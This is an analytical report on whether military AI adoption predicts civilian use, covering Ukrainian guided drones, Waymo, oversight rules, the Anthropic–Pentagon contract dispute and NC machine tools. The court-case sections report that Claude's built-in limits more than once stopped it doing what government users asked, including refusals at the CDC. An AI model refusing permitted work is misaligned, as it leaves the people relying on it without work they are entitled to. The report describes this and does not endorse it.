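In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) argues that AI now moves from research to combat in months, while earlier military technologies took years. Maven's first tools made that move in less than a year. If Kreps is right, armed forces might adopt new kinds of AI early enough to help forecasters predict civilian use. But several leading examples, including Maven and Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, recommend targets to people rather than acting alone. Maven also got its language model from the civilian market. Its main contractor, Palantir, announced in November 2024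 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, more than a year after Claude became available to the public.

### Guided drones in Ukraine

Jamming often cuts the radio link between a Ukrainian attack drone and its pilot just before the drone reaches its target. Terminal guidance partly solves this. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, finds it on the video and locks on. If the link then fails, software keeps the target in view and steers the drone into it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for $300.

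Drones that can navigate by themselves reach their targets about 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for other drones, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). The study relies on interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, who had reasons to be enthusiastic. The drones are also not very precise, according to the study, and troops expect them to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

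These drones act after approval, because the pilot chooses the target, but the pilot can't take the decision back once the link has failed. Pilots are still essential because software can't reliably tell a working tank from a wrecked one, or a soldier from a civilian. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that every unmanned system in the war still needed at least one pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

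In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Many units instead avoid jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person in full control. Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to solve the problem of lost links, but they can do so without autonomy.

### Replicator

In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to deliver "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By its deadline of August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most of them were Switchblades, small attack drones that cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

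Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was largely to blame. The programme had no budget line, so it depended on the Army, Navy and Air Force for money and had to use their existing contracts. Dating military adoption from the announcement would place it at least two years too early and might overstate the number of drones tenfold.

A military that has received AI software may not be using it. During fighting with Houthi forces off Yemen in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

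Civilian announcements have been no more reliable than military ones. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Announcements from either side are therefore not a fair basis for comparing military and civilian autonomy.

### DARPA's driving contests

The military contributed a lot to the development of driverless cars. In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest along a route of about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best vehicle got just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a similar course, and a team from Stanford University won $2 million. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock town, where vehicles had to obey traffic laws and deal with other cars. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's team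 won.

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and hired leading members of both winning teams. That project became Waymo, which opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 13 years after the last contest.

The armed forces had wanted the technology for themselves but got much less out of it. In 2000, Congress set a goal that one third of the military's ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015, and the military fell far short. American soldiers used thousands of small robots to dispose of bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but steered them by remote control.

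Remote control was still normal years later. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground vehicles and drones, all steered remotely. The CSIS study of Ukraine found that the country's defence companies had barely explored autonomous navigation for ground vehicles.

If driverless cars become widespread, anyone who relied on military use to predict civilian use will have failed to predict them. DARPA's spending would have been a better predictor, as it was with Siri, but a forecaster in 2007 would also have needed to know that a search-engine company would pay for the next decade of work.

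### Driverless taxis

Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and had about 4,000 cars in October (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In California alone, it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator figures reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Hubbard also reports that the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

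Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) also mentions a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would have meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Replicator is a good reason not to count these cars until Waymo has deployed them.

Waymo publishes its own safety record, which covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The company has an interest in the result, and it has to estimate part of the human crash rate because many of those crashes go unreported.

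*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by IIHS, a research group funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

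Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has approved, and remote operators in the United States and the Philippines tell a car what to do when it meets a situation it can't handle. But nobody has to supervise each trip, so the cars act alone within these limits. They therefore rank above Ukraine's attack drones on the scale, even though the drones operate in a war where autonomy is a major advantage.

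### Software agents

Software agents have no fixed place on the scale because the user often chooses their level of autonomy. A programmer can make a coding agent ask before running each command, watch it work and interrupt when necessary, or leave it to work alone overnight with access to only one project.

The agents' abilities are growing quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports lengths of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure in March 2025 was about an hour. METR estimates that the length is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

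But whether people let an AI system act on its own depends on how easily they can recover from its failures, as well as on its ability. A programmer may use an agent that fails half the time if tests catch the failures and bad code is easy to delete. A company would not let the same agent pay its suppliers. Ukrainian soldiers similarly tolerate failure because a cheap drone is easy to replace. One of them told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

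### What decides how much a machine may do alone

The strongest reason for autonomy is often the expense or danger of relying on a person. Autonomy saves a taxi company the driver's wages, but it may save an army driver's life, and on a ship under missile attack, waiting for a person to act could kill the whole crew. This usually favours the military adopting autonomy before civilians do.

Enemy jamming makes remote control less reliable, which gives armies a reason to use autonomous systems, but enemy deception makes those systems' decisions worse. US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and both sides in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. Other drivers may behave badly around a driverless taxi, but they rarely study how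 to defeat it.

It also matters who suffers from errors and who has to pay for them. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kreps, investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis defence system had performed as designed and its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. The United States later paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability, and the Navy kept using Aegis.

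Civilian companies have much less room for error than militaries. In October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit the pedestrian and dragged them about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because officials said the company had withheld information. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in 2024.

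Success at one task may be poor evidence of success at another because tasks differ in how much error they can tolerate. A guided drone that fails a quarter of the time is a big improvement for the army that uses it. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about one in 300,000 trips if the average trip is five miles. A guidance system could be thousands of times less reliable than a driverless taxi and still be worth using in war.

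Civilian developers usually have better training data than militaries. Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate. A military often doesn't know where it will fight next, and it may not keep the data it produces. A Navy official said the service captures only a tiny percentage of the data from its warships. Ukrainian companies partly make up for a lack of data by training small models on small sets of images and updating them often, but the models have to keep up with changes in the enemy's camouflage.

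Civilians can also control the setting more easily. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* (Sweeney, 2025) sorts settings by how well people can define their rules and see everything that matters. It classes chess as tightly bounded, driving as loosely bounded and war as unbounded. Sweeney, an Air Force officer, argues that machines do worse than people as a situation becomes more complex, though they are better at heavy calculation. For example, when a refuelling aircraft changes position, software can quickly work out how four fighters should take turns to refuel while two of them keep guarding an asset.

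Many military tasks are bounded, such as the refuelling problem and shooting down a missile over open sea, although war as a whole may not be. A forecaster should therefore compare tasks rather than whole sectors.

### Two cases

The first case below is a small drone flying the last kilometre of its route to attack a vehicle or deliver a parcel. The second is a lorry carrying goods along the same road every day, to a supermarket or to troops near the front.

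| Factor | Drone's last kilometre | Lorry on a regular route |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of having a person present | Favours military autonomy: jamming may cut off the pilot | Favours military autonomy: the driver may be killed |
| Jamming and deception | Mixed: jamming rewards autonomy, decoys confuse it | Favours civilians: an enemy can mine or block the road |
| Who bears errors, and liability | Favours military autonomy: a miss usually costs one cheap drone | Slightly favours military autonomy: a company is liable for crashes on public roads |
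| Training data | Roughly even: combat video is plentiful but soon out of date | Favours civilians: a company can record the same road thousands of times |
| Control of the setting | Favours military autonomy: the drone only has to follow one object for a few seconds, while a parcel drone must land safely near people | Favours civilians: a company can choose the road, the hours and the weather |

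Military autonomy should lead civilian autonomy in operating without a link to the operator, and it has. A parcel drone that loses its link can usually fly home, so its operator has less need for software that can continue the mission. Even if the same software could help a parcel drone find a garden, an attack drone's success rate would not show that the software was safe to use there.

Civilian autonomy should lead in the second case, and again it has. Mining companies have used driverless lorries since 2008 on their own sites, where they control who enters and the lorries repeat the same journeys. Armies had a stronger motive to replace drivers, since roadside bombs killed many of them in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the roads they used were unpredictable.

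These are explanations of results that were already known, not successful forecasts. The factors also have no agreed weights. For example, if saving a driver's life outweighed all the other factors combined, the army's lorry should have come first.

Steckler uses civilian experience to predict military experience. He argues that if Waymo's cars need human help on familiar streets, autonomous vehicles will have even more trouble in combat. The argument is reasonable for driving, though an army might accept a crash rate that would put a taxi company out of business.

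### Where the military might lead

The case that military use leads civilian use is strongest for tasks that an enemy makes urgent, such as navigating without GPS. American cruise missiles were already navigating in the 1980s by comparing the ground below them with stored maps. Civilians increasingly need alternatives to GPS too, because jamming near war zones affects airliners. A cheap system that worked on millions of military drones could well find civilian buyers.

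The military may lead in long outdoor flights over unfamiliar ground, but it doesn't lead in navigation without GPS generally. Navigation by camera works best at high altitude, where software can match the view with satellite images. Small drones that fly low have no equivalent images to compare, and they struggle in poor visibility. Among civilian products, some robot vacuum cleaners have mapped rooms with lasers since about 2010, and Waymo's taxis locate themselves partly by comparing what their sensors detect with detailed maps.

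Swarms are a weaker example because armies don't yet have full swarms, in which drones share information and adapt together. In early 2025 the CSIS study of Ukraine found only small-scale experiments. The head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026, even though the company would benefit from enthusiasm about autonomous drones. The drone groups now flying still have a pilot and depend on radio links that an enemy can jam.

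Civilians already coordinate far more machines than militaries do. Amazon had a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025. Central software directs them over a reliable network, whereas a military swarm would have to work without one. The ability to coordinate without a network might later help rescuers or firefighters in places with no signal, though most companies would find it cheaper to install a better network.

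Banks, hospitals and technology companies face constant cyber attacks, and for decades they have used security software that acts without human approval. Spam filters block messages, for example, and antivirus programs isolate files. The armed forces might still have reason to automate cyber defence first, because attacks can spread faster than people can respond and hostile governments often target armed forces first. But they buy much of their security software from companies that also supply civilians.

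Here too, the military's research has been more useful to civilians than its example. In 2016 DARPA held a contest in which seven computers found and repaired software flaws without human help. It ran a larger contest with AI models from 2023 to 2025, and teams released their tools for anyone to use. A hospital could have used one of these tools to repair its software before any military unit did.

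## Military and civilian rules on human oversight

Civilian rules against leaving decisions to computers go back to the 1970s. The Pentagon adopted a policy on human judgement in autonomous weapons in 2012, and the European Union passed a law on human oversight of civilian AI in 2024. The newer civilian rules took little from the military ones. In 2026 military and civilian rules have been diverging, most visibly in a legal fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

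### The main texts

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. American officials have kept the word "appropriate" flexible because a gun that defends a ship may need less supervision than a weapon that searches for targets over a city. Senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before troops receive it. Supervised defensive systems like the Phalanx don't need this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military reasons.

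The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but kept the central phrase. Weapons that use AI must now also follow the department's five principles from February 2020, which call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons were still in dispute in July 2026. That month, Tan (2026) argued for updating them in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* and complained that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

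One day after the Pentagon revised its directive, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is much more specific and covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses whether people can repay a loan.

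| Text | Date | Who has to follow it | What people must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | 2012, revised 2023 | The US military | Exercise "appropriate" judgement over the use of force |
| Pentagon AI principles | 2020 | The US military | Use judgement and care, and switch off a system that misbehaves |
| NIST framework | 2023 | Nobody, unless they choose to | Oversee the system under their organisation's own policies, and switch it off |
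| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Passed 2024, due to apply from December 2027 | Makers of high-risk AI for the EU market | Understand the system's limits, resist trusting it too much, overrule it and stop it |

### Who borrowed from whom

The lag from the military directive to Article 14 is twelve years if we count to when the EU passed the law, and fifteen if we count to when the duty starts to apply. But Article 14 wasn't the first civilian rule of its kind. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile. In 1995 an EU directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes alone. If we count to the 1995 directive instead, the civilian rule came 17 years before the military one.

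The EU's lawmakers also drew on civilian sources for the AI Act. Its preamble cites ethics guidelines that a group of experts wrote for the European Commission in April 2019. The first requirement in those guidelines was "human agency and oversight". The Pentagon published its principles ten months later. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD and an international industrial standard.

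The best evidence of military influence is an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2020 for civilian agencies. The order mentions the Pentagon's AI principles by name and directs agencies to maintain ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI that doesn't perform as intended. NIST's 2023 framework uses the same three verbs. Two of them appear in the Pentagon's principles and probably came from there, though the order doesn't give a source for the wording. The order came about nine months after the principles, and the framework almost three years after them. The Pentagon's influence was still small, because factories had emergency stop buttons long before it had AI principles.

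Some ideas also passed from the debate about weapons to civilian technology. Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2010s, and *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, developed it into a theory that could also cover self-driving cars. But the phrase came mainly from critics of military autonomy. The US government resisted it and preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the phrase did not appear in the Pentagon's rules.

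### Separate bodies of law

Military rules rarely carry over to civilian use, because lawmakers have deliberately kept the two sets of rules separate. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. If a police force or hospital later adopts an army's software, the Act applies from the start of that use, however long soldiers have used the software.

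The United States has a similar division. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires civilian agencies to provide human oversight for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that strongly affects people's rights or safety. It exempts national security systems.

Military and civilian oversight rules also rest on different law. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An attack that kills civilians can still be lawful, and the victims' families usually can't sue. Oversight in war exists largely to keep a commander responsible for decisions like these.

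Civilian law gives individuals more ways to object. In the United States, a lender must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for its decision. An employer can be liable for a hiring test that unjustifiably disadvantages one racial group, even unintentionally, and manufacturers can be liable for defective products. Oversight in these settings is partly a way to find and correct mistakes about individuals. Copying the Pentagon's directive would give a bank little help with this, because a rejected borrower wants to know what went wrong as well as who was responsible.

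### Moving apart in 2026

The Pentagon loosened its approach in January 2026. In the Department of War memorandum that set the 30-day rule, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", but he wanted less caution whether he meant it in the usual AI sense (how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want) or in the other sense officials use (agreement among themselves).

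Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses, and told his AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the memorandum. A new "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that are not in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so the board might be able to waive parts of it without a formal revision. In June, Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

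Civilian regulators were gaining powers in the same months. From 2 August, the European Commission could inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. In November, New York's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the state's AI safety laws.

Congress is also considering stricter rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval, in effect a licence, before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make the companies liable for some of the harm their models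 do to others. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and would set no binding federal safety standards.

But not every civilian rule became stricter. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. These duties include Article 14, the Act's most detailed rule on human oversight. The American bills deal mainly with which models companies may release, and much less with who must supervise a model once a hospital or bank is using it.

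A forecaster relying on the January memorandum would have expected civilian governments to give AI companies and their customers more freedom. The European delay fits that forecast, but the new powers and the bills do not. One year is a short test, though, and the bills may fail.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

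The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

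Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also thought that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

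Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objected that Anthropic's terms would restrict the department more than the law did. He also said the company had asked for a role in approving operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either restriction. If so, that is a serious practical problem, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that a supplier can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

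A contract that gives the supplier no veto is easier to justify when the law sets clear limits. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive that requires human judgement. A contract allowing "any lawful use" therefore lets the department decide how much human oversight a weapon needs. Anthropic's restriction would have been stricter than the military's own rule, but it was only a contractual promise, because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude.

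### The government's response

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

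Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the supply chain designation formal on 3 March. The Treasury, the State Department and the Office of Personnel Management were among the civilian agencies that quickly cut off Claude, although none of them had been part of the dispute.

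The government kept some contact with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here." In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. In California, it challenged the first designation, made under a law that Congress passed after becoming concerned in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. In Washington, it challenged the second designation, made under a 2018 supply chain law.

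Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its California claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which is the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. The company can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version first. The Pentagon remains free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

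On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation 2–1. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk, noting that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. In an April order, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the same judges had called the refusal the "impetus" for the designation.

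The judges disagreed partly because they were applying different laws, but they also worried about different risks. Lin's findings are a strong answer to the fear that Anthropic would sabotage Claude during a war, but a weaker one to the fear that Claude would refuse a task because of its training, which stays in the model after delivery. Lin discusses one case of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, which involved the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. Testing would probably catch many such refusals before an operation, but not all.

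Most outside briefs in the Washington case supported Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for the company from 149 former judges, retired military officers, technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google. AFPI says it filed the only brief supporting the government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, the surviving designation keeps Claude out of the military's systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and other companies.

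Both courts ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that refuses a demand for "any lawful use". They did not decide whether a government may make that demand, or how much human oversight an autonomous weapon needs. The rulings could matter to civilian companies that sell to the government, but they set no new rule for how a hospital or a bank must supervise AI.

### Whether contract terms spread

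Procurement is the most plausible way for military rules to reach civilians, since the same companies sell to both. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, provides a good test. In March 2026 it released a draft clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have let agencies use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing requests because of its supplier's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the supplier to retrain the model.

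The GSA's draft AI clause requires a means for human oversight and intervention. It cites the NIST framework, an executive order and guidance from the White House budget office. It doesn't cite Hegseth's memorandum, although it looked like the Pentagon's rule spreading to civilian agencies within about two months. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, from the law firm Burr & Forman, described the Anthropic dispute as part of the background.

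After industry objected, GSA revised the clause in June and dropped the "any lawful" licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision let agencies use a model only for the work in the contract, and only with the features that the supplier sells commercially. It also took its definitions of suppliers' roles from the NIST framework. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that GSA issued final language on 1 October, ahead of formal rulemaking. Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026) reports that this language took effect on 19 October and included some of the changes that industry groups had requested.

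A common cause could also explain why the March draft resembled the Pentagon's terms. Both came from the same administration, which had been trying to limit AI companies' influence over government work since at least July 2025, when Trump signed an order against buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas". GSA put that policy into its clause, and Hegseth's memorandum includes a similar ban on ideological "tuning". Trump's order, which applied to the whole federal government, came about six months before Hegseth's memorandum for the military.

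GSA's clause applies only to what the government buys. Military contracts could still affect businesses and households by changing AI companies' general usage policies. Anthropic instead wrote a separate, looser policy for the Pentagon and kept more restrictions for everyone else. Separate terms make it easy for a company to satisfy a military customer without changing its terms for civilians.

OpenAI is a partial exception. In January 2024 it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its general usage policy, and said that some national security work fitted its mission. It kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons. Military demand probably influenced the company's general rules, but the change did not affect how a business had to supervise a chatbot that answers customers or screens job applicants.

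The Anthropic dispute had a larger effect on which models civilians could use. Within about a week of Trump's order, Claude was no longer available on the Treasury's systems, and GSA had suspended it on a platform that serves other agencies. Hegseth's ban would have gone further by making any company with a military contract choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin blocked the measures with a preliminary injunction in late March, and MeriTalk reported that by April Anthropic could again work with agencies outside the Pentagon.

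## Effects on jobs in the military and in civilian work

Troop numbers help very little in predicting how AI will affect civilian jobs, because AI could halve the work in a military office without changing how many people work there. The armed forces' findings about particular tasks are more useful.

### Why troop numbers are a poor guide

If people's working hours stay the same, then for small percentage changes:

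change in jobs ≈ change in output − change in output per worker

A company whose output per worker rises by 10% while its sales rise by 4% needs about 6% fewer workers. It has a reason to employ fewer because it keeps the wages it saves.

Congress sets the size of the American active-duty force each year, at about 1.3 million people for 2026. Recruits sign contracts that usually last several years, and each unit has a set number of posts at each rank. A commander who finds a faster way to work earns no profit by giving up staff, and might need them in a war. Higher productivity therefore tends to increase output rather than reduce jobs.

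In Army exercises, Project Maven sharply reduced the number of people needed for targeting, but the military used it mainly to find more targets. Steckler concludes that such systems greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes on Iran. By contrast, an insurance company that processed claims 50 times faster would not receive 50 times as many claims.

Armed forces also promote almost entirely from within, so an army that stops recruiting privates will be short of sergeants ten years later. It would therefore have a reason to keep recruiting even if AI did much of a junior soldier's work. A company that stops hiring junior programmers can later hire experienced ones from its competitors.

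### Numerically controlled machine tools

Machine tools, such as lathes and drills, cut or shape metal. Skilled machinists traditionally guided them with wheels and levers. A numerically controlled (NC) tool instead follows a program, which early machines read from punched tape. The US Air Force began funding the technology in 1949, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working machine in 1952. Defence contractors, rather than troops, used the early machines, so this case shows more about military funding and purchasing than about military use.

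*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) describes why these tools spread slowly. The Air Force wanted to make helicopter rotor parts with more precision than even skilled machinists could easily achieve. MIT's machine could do this, but it was too expensive for most companies. Early buyers were mainly aircraft manufacturers, which did much of their work under government contracts that covered their costs and added a fee, so they had little reason to avoid an expensive machine. The armed forces eventually had to lease about 120 machines to manufacturers to make the technology better known.

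NC tools went on sale in 1955, but by 1983 they were still only 4.7% of the machine tools in American metalworking, according to *CIM Diffusion* (Tchijov, 1987). The share was low partly because machine tools last a long time, and factories were still using many that they had bought before NC became affordable.

| Age of machine tools in 1983 | Share that were numerically controlled |
|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 17.3% |
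| 5–9 years | 6.4% |
| 10–19 years | 2.6% |
| 20 years or more | 0.8% |
| All ages | 4.7% |

Even among the newest machines, fewer than one in five were numerically controlled (NC). Price was still a large obstacle, because an NC metal-cutting machine cost on average about 13 times as much as a conventional one. NC lathes spread faster as their price fell from about ten times that of ordinary lathes in the early 1970s to four times in 1985.

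Japanese manufacturers did much to make NC affordable. American manufacturers used sensors to check the position of the cutting edge, while the Japanese left these out and assumed the tool had moved correctly. The Japanese machines were not precise enough for aircraft at first, but they suited other industries and cost much less. From the mid-1970s, microprocessors made the machines cheaper and more flexible. By 1981 Japan had more than 60% of the world market for computerised lathes, and the United States had about 10%.

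### What happened to machinists

Boustan and colleagues also measured the effect on jobs. They started with the types of machine tool that each American industry had in 1958, then used exports from other countries to estimate how quickly each type became computerised. An industry that relied on lathes, for example, was more exposed than one whose tools were harder to automate. Using foreign exports reduces the risk of mistaking changes in American demand for effects of the technology.

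From 1970 onwards, industries more exposed to the machines raised output per worker and cut production jobs. They needed fewer workers with only a high-school education and more with college degrees. The study found no sign that employment in these industries was already following a different trend before the machines spread, which makes another cause less likely.

The effect on whole communities was milder. In the more exposed areas, growth in other manufacturing and in wholesale and retail trade made up for the metalworking jobs that men lost. Women's total employment rose, and some workers went back to college. Union members largely avoided the job losses, because unionised companies either adopted the machines more slowly or reduced their staff more gradually.

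A forecaster in 1955 could have predicted from the Air Force's machine that factories would eventually need fewer machinists for the same work. But most of the effect came more than 20 years later, after other countries had developed cheaper machines. The forecaster also could have learned little from the military's experience about where the machinists would find other work.

### Noble and his critics

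The historian David Noble argued that the Air Force influenced both how much control machinists had over their work and how many of them factories needed. His *Forces of Production* (1984) describes numerical control as a choice by powerful institutions rather than an inevitable technical advance. General Electric had already developed an alternative called record playback in 1946–47, according to a summary of Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design*. The machine recorded the movements as a machinist made the first part by hand, then repeated them.

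Record playback still depended on a machinist's skill. With numerical control, an engineer in an office could write the program, and a less skilled worker could run the machine. Noble argued that this appealed to managers who wanted more control over a unionised workforce, and that military money helped numerical control win out over record playback even though it had no clear economic advantage.

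According to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, most academic reviewers praised the book. But the labour historian David Brody thought that Noble was dogmatic and that corporate managers and the military had wanted different things. Merritt Roe Smith, a historian of technology, admired the research but criticised Noble for neglecting economic explanations.

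B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the industry, gave an economic explanation in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Kuttner argued that numerical control was a practical way to make between 50 and 2,000 copies of a part. Smaller batches suited skilled handwork, and larger ones justified a specialised machine. In small workshops, experienced machinists usually planned the work and ran the new tools, so their jobs became more skilled. Kuttner accepted that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting, but said they owned fewer than 10% of the machines.

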